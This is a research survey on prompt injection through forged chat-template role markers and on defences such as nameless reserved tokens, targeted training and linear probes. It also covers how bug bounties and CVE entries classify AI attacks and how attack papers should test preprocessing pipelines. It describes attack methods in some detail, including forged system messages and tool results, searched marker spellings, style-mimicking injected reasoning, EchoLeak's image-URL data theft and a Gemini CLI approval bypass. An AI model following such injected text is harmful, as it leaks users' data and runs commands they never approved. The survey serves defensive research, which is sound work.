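Zhan and colleagues applied the same character-by-character split to their own cases. On Qwen3-8B it lowered the attack success rate by 54 points, compared with a control that had the same number of tokens. They then measured the probability as the earlier paper had, using only cases where the forged template succeeded and the plain version failed:

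| Model | Probability with reserved ids | Probability with split markers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.998% | 99.860% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.52% | 55.72% |

The Qwen3-8B row reproduces the earlier result almost exactly. The probability started above 99% in every case, which left little room to measure a change. Zhan and colleagues measured it after supplying the opening of a tool call, so it also couldn't show whether the model would have made a call at all. The attack success rate measures what the agent does when it writes the whole response itself, which is closer to what a defender needs to know.

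The choice of cases didn't explain the earlier result. When Zhan and colleagues applied the same selection to their main experiment, Δ for harmful tools on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

### What gives a reserved marker its authority?

The reserved id is only a row number in the model's table of vectors. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the id or the vector mattered by leaving every token in place and replacing the vectors at the marker positions. The results table shows how often the attack then triggered a harmful tool.

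| Vector at the marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Another reserved token's | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Average of the marker's subwords | 76.9% | 58.4% |

A different reserved token worked about as well as the real marker on both models. On Llama-3.1, an ordinary token with a similar vector worked about as well too. The marker's effect on the model therefore comes from its learned vector, not its id.

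Reserved markers seem to get much of their power from instruction tuning. In three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the markers were reserved, while the base model showed no meaningful increase. Zhan and colleagues suggest that because reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries during this training, the model learns to treat their vectors as a sign that someone new is giving instructions.

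Both answers about the tokenizer are therefore correct for this attack. Code outside the model lets an attacker obtain the marker, and training determines how much effect the marker has. A developer can fix the code without retraining the model, but the usual fix is incomplete.

### What the usual setting misses

Hugging Face's tokenizer library has an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary subwords, which corresponds to the Split condition. The option affects only tokens listed as special in a model's configuration file. Many of these files list the role markers as special but the markers for tool calls and tool results as ordinary added tokens. The option leaves those tool markers as single tokens and gives no error message.

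Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed tool-use or reasoning delimiters that an attacker could produce from text. Yang and colleagues used a different method and got a similar result. With the option on, 56.6% of the 256 tokenizers they audited still let typed text produce at least one reserved id. The share was 84.7% for Qwen models and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

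The missed markers delimit the channel through which an agent reads material from strangers. When Zhan and colleagues built forged text from these markers alone, the reserved ids raised the attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points. Its success rates were still 18 to 51 points lower than those of a forged system message.

### Making reserved ids impossible to type

Yang and colleagues propose separate encoders for the template and the messages. They copy the model's tokenizer and empty the table that maps marker strings to reserved ids. This copy encodes all message text. It splits ordinary text as before but cannot produce a reserved id. The software that applies the template inserts those ids directly as numbers. The reserved tokens keep their vectors but no longer have a string that anyone could type, so the researchers call them *nameless*.

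The guarantee is simple to state. If *C* is the set of reserved ids the template uses and *E(s)* is the set of ids that the message encoder produces from a string *s*, then

E(s) ∩ C = ∅ for every string s.

A filter that relies on a list of forbidden spellings can't provide this guarantee. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations on the marker strings, including some that Unicode normalization turns back into the originals. Without a defence, 27.3% of them produced a reserved id, compared with 5.1% with the Hugging Face option. None did with nameless tokens, which follows from the design.

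The change barely affected performance on ordinary text. Every attack-free prompt produced the same tokens as before, and average accuracy on three standard tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% before. The change also preserved text that legitimately mentions the markers, such as a programmer's log file. On questions about such text, the five tested models averaged 59.9% with nameless tokens, 8.5% with standard tokenization and 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers. Standard tokenization did badly partly because a model ends its own message when it tries to copy a marker.

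The effect on attacks was much less consistent. Yang and colleagues placed the same hostile instruction in a user's message with different text before it. The system message only described the task.

| What precedes the instruction | Success, standard tokenization | Success, nameless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
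| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Nameless tokens stopped most forged tool results, although nearly all of that improvement came from one of the two models whose templates support tools. They barely affected forged user messages, because text shaped like a marker worked almost as well as the real marker. Forged system messages succeeded more often, with their success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rising from 25.7% to 90.9%. Reserved ids had allowed the forged text to split the conversation into separate messages. Without them, the instruction stayed inside the user's real message, where the models were more likely to obey it.

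These figures seem to conflict with the large gaps that Zhan and colleagues found, but the attack conditions differed. The instruction that Yang and colleagues used already succeeded 62.5% of the time with no markers, so a reserved id had less room to raise the success rate. When they added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the unmarked instruction succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B only 4.1% of the time. A forged user message still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokens reduced this to 50.0%, a 48-point drop close to what Zhan and colleagues found for the same model. Without the extra sentence, the drop was 0.3 points.

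Removing the reserved ids is therefore most useful when the model already resists plain instructions from untrusted sources, because otherwise an attacker has little need to forge a marker.

### Training models to ignore imitation markers

A developer could instead train the model not to trust imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B by showing it a conversation in which a tool result contained an injection, then asking whether a quoted passage came from a tool.

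They trained one version of the model on *content-only* injections, which sound like a user but contain no markers, and another on injections with imitation markers. The markers reached the model as ordinary text, as they would with nameless tokens. The table shows how often each version answered correctly about injections it had not seen in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained on content-only injections | Trained on imitation markers |
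|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Content-only injection | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training worked perfectly on new examples of the kind of injection it covered, including marker styles left out of training. It gave little or no protection against the other kind. Edelman and colleagues didn't test a version trained on both, and they accept that future training data might stop the attacks they studied. They worry that a model can answer correctly in training by relying on a cue that a different attack can fake.

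They reproduced the problem in a two-layer model trained on artificial conversations. After instruction tuning, the model identified speakers by the style of their messages and ignored the markers. Training it against misleading styles made it rely on markers, but it didn't learn to distinguish real ones from imitations. Neither stage of training included imitation markers, so relying on any marker fit the data as well as relying only on real ones.

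Nameless tokens give a guarantee about every possible string and need no retraining, but they don't protect against imitation. Training can reduce the effect of imitation, but it doesn't guarantee protection against the next attack and may lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested models whose developers had trained them to separate instructions from data. The strongest model, which used a method called ASIDE, almost completely resisted all four attacks they tried on it, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a model without the separation.

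Combining the remedies isn't always better than using one, even if each works well alone, so a developer should test the combined system. When combined with another separation method, nameless tokens reduced the success rate of forged user messages from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%.

Edelman and colleagues recommend detection. The software running a model always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it needs only an estimate of how the model represents the text's source. They get this estimate from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether each token belongs to a tool result. If the probe indicates that the model represents part of a web page as a user's message, the software can flag it.

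The probes learned from conversations made of random tokens, so their training data contained no injections. On two open-weight models, they detected more than 99% of the injections that had fooled the model at least once, with no false alarms on the clean test conversations. Asking the model who had sent the text was less reliable. When the injection included an instruction to say that everything came from a tool, this method caught almost none on one model and 25% on the other. The probes detect only impersonation, so they would miss a hostile instruction that isn't disguised as coming from someone else.

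### What remains after the pipeline is fixed

Even if a service's tokenizer never converts typed text into a reserved id, an attacker can still look for ordinary text that has the same effect. Zhan and colleagues tested this by encoding all forged markers as subwords and trying more than 100 replacement spellings on each model. The table shows how often the best attack triggered a harmful tool on cases they had not used to choose the spelling.

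| Model | No defence | Defence, six spellings fixed in advance | Defence, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The defence seemed to reduce the attacker's success by up to 52 points against the six fixed spellings, but it reduced it by at most 12 against the search. On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector was similar to the reserved token's, as in the vector experiment. The pipeline delivers such tokens correctly, so the remaining problem is a model weakness. Replaying only the original attack would have greatly overstated the defence's benefit, as happened with the defences against image scaling.

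Commercial models are also vulnerable to imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues tested several on AgentDojo's office tasks, where the forged markers arrived as ordinary text. To measure impersonation separately from a model's willingness to do something harmful, they compared how often it carried out a request in a tool result with how often it carried out the same request from the real user:

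| Model | Request from the user | Request in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For three of these models, the forged request was about as effective as a real one. The test made the attack somewhat easier by inserting the injected text into the tool result without escaping any characters. With AgentDojo's standard formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. It worked on both models when the tool results used JSON, another common format, with line breaks and quotation marks escaped.

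An attacker may not need any markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. They trained probes on identical passages placed in different roles, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the role markers. They then put reasoning that a model had written during a conversation inside a genuine user message. The probe gave an average probability of 85% that this text was the model's own reasoning and 2% that it came from the user, even though the real markers labelled it as user text.

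This confusion affects what models do. Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning, to harmful requests. Six models that had complied with at most 4% of the requests under earlier attacks now complied with about 60% on average. Rewording the invented reasoning in a neutral style while keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

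Edelman and colleagues agree that style can mislead models but find that markers matter too, and that the balance between them varies by model. In their who-said-what test, style alone rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but imitation markers often did, while style was more effective than imitation markers against GPT-5.4. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another, even if both have the same tokenizer settings.

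## How do vendors and vulnerability databases classify these failures?

Many AI companies run a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems, such as text in an email that can make an assistant leak private data. The companies sort these reports mainly by what the attacker gained, whom it harmed and whether there is something specific to fix, and rarely by whether the fault lay in the pipeline or the model.

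### What the bug bounties cover

Microsoft's published severity scale for AI vulnerabilities puts prompt injection and adversarial examples in the same category, "inference manipulation", and rates both by their security impact. An attack that steals another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if they have to click something. A faint pattern that makes a photo app label a cat as a dog would presumably rate low, while one that makes an agent send out the victim's files could be critical, even if both exploit the same weakness in the model.

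Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, pays up to $8,000 for inference manipulation and up to $30,000 for code injection. It excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to extract the system prompt, and cases where the model only simulates running code. Researchers can report harmful content through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm", but such reports don't qualify for this bounty.

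Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Researchers must therefore know whether the model or Microsoft's software is at fault, which is often hard to tell from outside. For example, Liu and Ming could only infer, from differences between services, that their PDF attacks mostly exploited the pipeline.

OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. As of July 2024, the security bounty's rules excluded *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. OpenAI explained that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The rules made an exception for issues that also had a verifiable security impact on a covered service.

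OpenAI (2026) introduced a safety bounty in March for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections in which a third party's text makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack has to work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check, but it can exclude serious attacks. For example, an injected email that worked on 20% of recipients wouldn't qualify, but it would affect about 200 people if an attacker sent it to 1,000.

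Ordinary jailbreaks are outside the safety bounty too, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, researchers looked for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks.

Google launched a separate bug bounty for AI products in October 2025. Two of its security managers admitted that the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* lists base rewards of up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. An indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home qualifies, for example, but jailbreaks and hallucinations don't.

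According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the earlier program excluded jailbreaks because they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Another reason was that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters when only the first person to report a bug gets paid.

Google's position on misclassification is less clear. Its 2023 rules covered adversarial perturbations, as Tech Newsday's *Google expands AI bug bounty program rewards* (2023) reported. The reward categories that Particle News lists don't include misclassification, so a wrong label may now have to cause one of the listed harms, such as data theft, to qualify for a reward.

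Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report by email. Anthropic doesn't name prompt injection or misclassification in the exclusion. Researchers apply to join its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and must sign a non-disclosure agreement to participate. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one round in which the company offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that consistently worked across many topics.

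| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Covered if it causes a listed harm | Excluded | No category of its own |
| Microsoft | Covered if it affects another user's security | Harmful content goes to a separate category | Rated by security impact |
| OpenAI | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | Excluded, apart from private bounties | Not named |
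| Anthropic | Not named in the exclusion | Separate safety program | Not named in the exclusion |

The wider industry follows a similar pattern. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often those policies included or excluded some common issues.

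| Issue | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Adversarial examples have a high inclusion rate of 80%, but only five policies mention them.

To explain their exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and only two said they couldn't patch the problem. This suggests that most vendors care more about whether a failure affects security than whether they can fix it, although OpenAI has emphasized the lack of a fix.

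A pipeline weakness can go unrepaired even when a simple code change would fix it. Piao and colleagues write that Boucher's team received little response when they reported their invisible-character attacks to commercial services. Most providers didn't implement fixes at the time.

### What a CVE entry records

A company can pay for a report and fix the problem without telling anyone else. A *CVE entry* makes a vulnerability public. It gives a weakness in a product a unique identifier, such as CVE-2026-22778, so that researchers, vendors and customers know they are discussing the same one. The CVE Program authorizes organizations, including many software vendors, to assign them. An identifier doesn't indicate how urgently customers need to act. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, one speaker described the program's purpose as solving a naming problem.

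According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for October, its AI working group had drafted a playbook on when vulnerabilities in AI systems should receive CVE identifiers. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The group attributed most of the problems to the software built around a model and few to the model itself.

Vendors can set narrower rules for their own products. OpenAI (2025) doesn't assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other model safety problems. It also generally doesn't assign them to problems on its own servers, only to important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes. Someone who reports a prompt injection in ChatGPT could therefore earn a reward from the safety bounty without the problem receiving a CVE entry.

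The vLLM flaw described earlier, which let an attacker run commands on a server, is a straightforward case for a CVE entry. Last Week in AI (2026) notes that the attacker didn't need to log in. The fix works with any language model the server runs, and an administrator can tell from the version number whether a server has it.

Entries for prompt injection can look much the same. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The listing gives the affected versions and the releases that fixed them. A customer can install the update without knowing whether GitLab changed how it builds prompts, restricted what the model could read or blocked the route the attacker used to extract the data.

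A 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which lets an AI agent run Python code, normally after a person approves it. A crafted prompt could pass a setting through another tool and bypass the approval step. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. Although the attack starts with a prompt, the entry describes a failure of the approval step, which a programmer can repair without retraining the model.

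EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. If the victim later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions, which told it to put private data into the web address of an image. The browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image, without the victim clicking anything.

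Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public CVE entry describes the information leak but not the fix. Stopping data from leaving through the image address would prevent this theft without making the model better at ignoring instructions in emails.

| Case | What the attacker could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Run commands on the server | Software update, version 0.14.1 |
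| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Read a private issue | Software updates, including 17.8.2 |
| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | Run code without approval | Software update, version 0.8.5 |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Steal data available to Copilot | Change on Microsoft's servers |

A server-side flaw like EchoLeak would generally not get a CVE identifier under OpenAI's rules. The lack of a CVE entry is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe, because the vendor's policy may be the only reason for it.

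Some entries are also closer to ordinary jailbreaks. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes prompts that appear to comply with a chatbot's restrictions but contain hidden conditions that trigger forbidden answers. The attacker didn't need access to the underlying system. OpenAI would probably treat a similar bypass in ChatGPT as a model safety issue and not assign it a CVE identifier.

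### Two attacks on the Gemini CLI

Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack and a separate attack by the security company Tracebit both made Google's Gemini CLI leak data without asking the user. Google responded differently to the two because Trail of Bits' attack ran with user approval switched off, while Tracebit's bypassed an approval check that was switched on.

In the first case, Google responded that Trail of Bits had used a non-default configuration of the Gemini CLI. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which switched off the approval step. Both accounts can be true, because Zapier's default differs from the Gemini CLI's. A user who follows Zapier's standard setup may not realize that it turns off a safeguard in the Gemini CLI.

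The configuration Google pointed to explains why the program sent calendar data without the user's confirmation, but not why the model received a different image from the one the user saw. Trail of Bits also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on Gemini's web interface, where the Gemini CLI's settings don't apply.

Other vendors also exclude problems that depend on a user's settings. Microsoft's Copilot bounty normally doesn't reward vulnerabilities "based on user configuration or action". An early 2026 Microsoft bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot also excluded user-created agents with an insecure design. These rules limit a vendor's responsibility for choices it didn't make, but they can leave nobody responsible when two companies' products are unsafe only in combination.

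Tracebit's attack exploited a clearer coding error. The Gemini CLI normally asks permission before running a command, but lets users approve a familiar command for the rest of the session. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* explains that the program checked only the start of the input for an approved command. An attacker could append a harmful command, and the program would run both. A large block of spaces hid the harmful command from the displayed output.

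The attack began with a prompt injection hidden in a long software licence, inside a file the model was likely to read. The model followed the injected instructions and produced a command that exploited the faulty check.

Tracebit reported the problem on June 27, 2025, and Google fixed it on July 25 in version 0.1.14. Tracebit confirmed that the program now asks permission for every command in the input. The model might still follow the hidden instructions, but the user could refuse the harmful command.

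In a statement about Tracebit's attack, Google said the program's security model centred on *sandboxing*, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Users who ran it without a sandbox saw a persistent warning, though Tracebit pointed out that this was the default setting. Google still fixed the approval check, which users had reason to rely on.

Google could respond to both attacks without deciding whether following hidden text was a model weakness. It could identify and correct a broken check in Tracebit's case, and attribute the unapproved action to a setting in Trail of Bits' case. The resizing problem also has a specific fix, but it was easy to overlook because it didn't by itself give the attacker permission to do anything.

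### Does a flaw need a specific fix?

These rules suggest that a failure is most likely to count as a vulnerability if it crosses a security boundary, such as the one protecting another user's data, and someone can make a specific repair. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this approach in the CVE system, which it says exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses".

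NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have a CVE entry. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help people fix it? NVIDIA believes the answer to both is almost always no. In its view, jailbreaks and adversarial examples exploit normal model behaviour, so the application should control access, monitor queries and filter outputs.

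There are strong practical reasons for this approach. An administrator can respond to an entry for vLLM by installing an update. An entry stating that an image classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations would apply to almost any classifier and give the administrator no comparable step to take. Listing each attack separately could also produce an endless number of entries for one underlying weakness. Zhan and colleagues, for example, tried more than 100 spellings on each model when they searched for replacements for role markers, and each spelling that worked would need its own entry.

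The CVE system also has limited capacity. Participants in the July 2026 forum said AI tools were increasing the number of vulnerability reports, including duplicates and false positives, and that the workload was hard to sustain. Entries that don't lead to a repair would add to that workload.

But NVIDIA's argument that the model is behaving normally is less convincing. NVIDIA says a misclassifying model "applies its parameters as trained", which is true of everything a trained model does, including things its developers specifically tried to prevent. If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and an unusual way of splitting the text makes it comply, the model has failed at part of its intended function even though its arithmetic is correct.

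NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application rather than the database. But a programmer can prevent ordinary SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, and language models offer no equally reliable separation. Even if the tokens that mark the boundary have no text form, a model may follow text that imitates them. An application developer can therefore limit the damage but can't always remove the cause.

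Some model weaknesses are also specific enough to be worth recording. Removing reserved ids protected Llama-3.1-8B from forged messages far better than it protected Qwen3-8B, which would be useful to a developer choosing between them. Retraining can also reduce a weakness, as it did for Laya, and a record could identify the improved version of the model.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has corrupted during training. These may deserve a CVE entry because the weights are a specific file that people can identify and avoid. The same is true of any released model with an unusually severe and reproducible weakness, even if it is unintentional. The better reason for excluding most model weaknesses is that many models share them, not that they are impossible to identify.

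The criterion therefore works well for deciding which updates customers need, but poorly for recording everything known to go wrong. Keller's *No CVE, no problem* objects that AI has no equivalent, internationally adopted standard for describing vulnerabilities, which leads to inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs. A company that buys an AI service can look up known bugs in its software but may have no comparable way to check whether researchers have repeatedly broken its model.

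Some pipeline weaknesses also go unrecorded. OSV has a public entry for vLLM's mishandling of transparent images, whereas OpenAI would generally not assign a CVE identifier to the same fault on its own servers. Customers might see the same wrong answer in both cases, but only vLLM users would have a public identifier and a version to check.

### Proposals for reporting other flaws

Several proposals would record AI flaws without treating each one as a software vulnerability. Piao and colleagues cite calls for standardized reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Some of these proposals also cover bias, misuse and doubts about whether a system does what its developer claims.

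Passing reports along would be especially useful for weaknesses that several products share. A researcher who finds an attack on an open-weight model may be able to contact its developer, but not every company that built a service on it. Those companies could add safeguards even if the developer had no complete fix. Legal protection for researchers matters because they may have to test a live service to find the problem. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those mentioning AI offered some protection, compared with 18% of the rest.

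Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for connecting existing systems for sharing vulnerability information with newer efforts to catalogue AI risks. It points out that data poisoning and adversarial examples don't fit the usual assumption that a vendor can fix a problem with a patch or configuration change. A shared system would let security teams receive reports of both conventional vulnerabilities and AI risks, but they would still need to know which ones they could act on.

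The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of weakness, whereas CVE entries identify vulnerabilities in particular products. Cisco describes CWE-1039 as covering automated recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle adversarial perturbations. Another entry, CWE-1427, covers software that builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. These entries give researchers common names for recurring problems, but a customer can't learn from them which models have those problems or how badly.

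Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. Most involved harmful or misleading content, which vendors often exclude from their bug bounties. Vendors and academic researchers concentrated instead on technical vulnerabilities. Incident reports can show that a failure matters outside the laboratory, but they cover only failures that someone noticed, and a news story about a wrong answer may not include enough detail to identify the cause.

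Separate reporting channels help only if some of the information they collect becomes public. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* includes a form anyone can use to report jailbreaks that consistently bypass the company's safeguards against biological threats. Publishing a working prompt could help an attacker, but a public record could omit the prompt and still list the affected model versions, the type of attack and whether the developer has reduced the problem.

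## How should an attack paper describe and test what it attacked?

If a paper reports only that an attack fooled an image classifier, readers can't tell whether to update a library, retrain the model or do both. A public record based on that paper would be no more precise. Researchers can avoid this by describing the pipeline, testing its parts separately and limiting their claims to what they tested.

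### Describing the target

The description should start with where the attacker's input enters the system. An attacker who uploads a file has less control than one who can set the model's input numbers directly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that research on adversarial examples often assumes this direct access without saying so.

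The paper should then list what the pipeline does to the input, with the library, version and settings for each step. The name of a method isn't enough, because "bilinear" resizing works differently in OpenCV and Pillow, and PyTorch's default has changed between versions. Hardware can matter too. *SysNoise* notes that many decoding chips use a different colour format from the red, green and blue values that most networks receive in training.

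Finally, the paper should say whether its claim concerns the model, the preprocessor or the whole system, because each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim about | Where the attacker makes the change | What the paper has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The model, *f* | The model's own input | The model answers wrongly although its input is faithful |
| The preprocessor, *t* | The raw file or text | The output of *t* differs from what a person sees, whichever model receives it |
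| The system, *f∘t* | The raw file or text | The final answer is wrong |

An invented description might read: "The attacker uploads a PNG file through the public API. The service decodes it with Pillow 11.3 and shrinks it to 224×224 pixels with OpenCV 4.12's bilinear method, then passes it to a ResNet-50. The attacker knows these steps but not the model's weights. We claim a weakness in the resizing step."

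Researchers who can't see the pipeline can still describe the product precisely. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tests three spam-filtering apps and lists each one's version, phone, operating system and settings, along with what counted as a detection. The researchers sent the messages from a new SIM card so that a blocked number wouldn't affect the results. Their findings support claims about *f∘t* but don't show which part of an app failed.

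Publishing the code and the trained model fills in details that a description leaves out. Carlini and colleagues recommend including a single command that runs the complete defence on an input. Without working files, other researchers may not be able to repeat a test. The SMS researchers downloaded 33 spam-detection models from Hugging Face and could run only 11, because the rest had missing files or configuration errors.

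### Testing the model alone and the whole system

A paper that claims to explain a failure should report success rates for three attacks: one on the model alone, one that targets the whole system but ignores the pipeline, and one that targets the whole system and accounts for the pipeline. If only the attack that ignores the pipeline does badly, some of its changes were being lost in preprocessing. If the attack that accounts for the pipeline does better than the attack on the model alone, the pipeline is making the system easier to attack. When the pipeline includes a resizer, the paper should give the size of the change in both raw and scaled form, since the earlier experiments led to opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

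Each success rate should reflect the strongest attack available for each image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools images 31 to 80. Each succeeds on 50% of the images, but an attacker who can try both will fool 80. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as fooled if any of the attacks works on it.

Repeating the test with a stronger preprocessor means testing a different system, and the result can change greatly. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tests attacks on four open-source models that read both images and text. M-Attack, an existing method, succeeded 60.73% of the time on average without a defence, but only 13.83% of the time behind a diffusion purifier.

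### A two-by-two example

The substitution test described earlier changes either the preprocessor or the model. Adding a run that changes both gives a fourth result, which shows how the two components interact.

Suppose researchers test an ordinary and a hardened preprocessor, each with an ordinary and a robustly trained model. They rebuild the attack for each of the four systems and keep the attacker's limits the same. These are the invented success rates:

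| | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preprocessing | 80% | 50% |
| Hardened preprocessing | 40% | 30% |

The researchers can report that the attack succeeds against the original system 80% of the time. Hardening the preprocessor lowers this by 40 percentage points, robust training lowers it by 30, and doing both lowers it by 50, which still leaves a success rate of 30%. An operator who can make only one of these changes should harden the preprocessor, at least against this attack.

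The researchers can't say what percentage of the attack is due to the preprocessor, because the figure depends on which fix they apply first and neither order is more correct. Hardening the preprocessor accounts for 40 of the 50 points of reduction (80%) if they do it first, but only 20 points (40%) if they retrain the model first.

The discrepancy comes from the *interaction* between the components:

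80 − 50 − 40 + 30 = 20 points.

It would be zero if each change had the same effect whether or not the researchers had made the other. A simple way to get these results is to attack 100 images that divide as follows:

| When the attack works | Number of images |
|---|---|
| On all four systems | 30 |
| Whenever the preprocessor is ordinary | 20 |
| Whenever the model is ordinary | 10 |
| Only when both are ordinary | 20 |
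| Never | 20 |

Fixing either component protects the 20 images for which the attack needs both weaknesses. The researchers could divide the credit equally by convention, but they would not have measured that split.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether rates are compared by ratio or by difference. If the last success rate were 25% instead of 30%, hardening the preprocessor would halve the rate for both models, but it would lower the rate by 40 percentage points for one and 25 for the other. Publishing all four rates lets readers make either comparison.

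The researchers also need enough images. If they use a separate set of *n* images for each system, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about

1.96 × √(Σ p(1 − p)/n), summed over the four success rates *p*.

With 200 images per system, the interaction is 20 points, give or take 13. With 50, the margin is 26 points, so there may be no interaction. Using the same images for all four systems usually makes the estimate more precise.

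The hardened preprocessor may still help the attacker, so the remaining 30% isn't necessarily a model weakness. The researchers can check this by attacking the robust model alone under a comparable limit. If that attack also succeeds about 30% of the time, the preprocessor probably isn't helping the attacker.

### Controlling for side effects

A new preprocessor can cause errors without an attack. Suppose a hardened resizer blurs images slightly, so the classifier mislabels 10 of 100 untouched photographs. An attack then fools it on 27 of the other 90. The attack's success rate is 30%, but counting the 10 original errors as successes would give 37%. The paper should report each system's accuracy on untouched inputs and calculate success rates only on images that all the systems being compared originally label correctly.

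Tests of language models need a similar baseline, because the models sometimes give unsafe answers to plain requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) presents each request both directly and as a jailbreak. Across the systems it tested, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Three large systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. According to the benchmark's report, a small or negative difference may mean that the model is robust or that it couldn't understand the altered request. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by altering harmless questions in the same way and checking whether the model still answers them.

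Some side effects need a specific control. For example, Zhan and colleagues matched token counts, and Shill and Nandi checked for false accusations on unaltered human writing.

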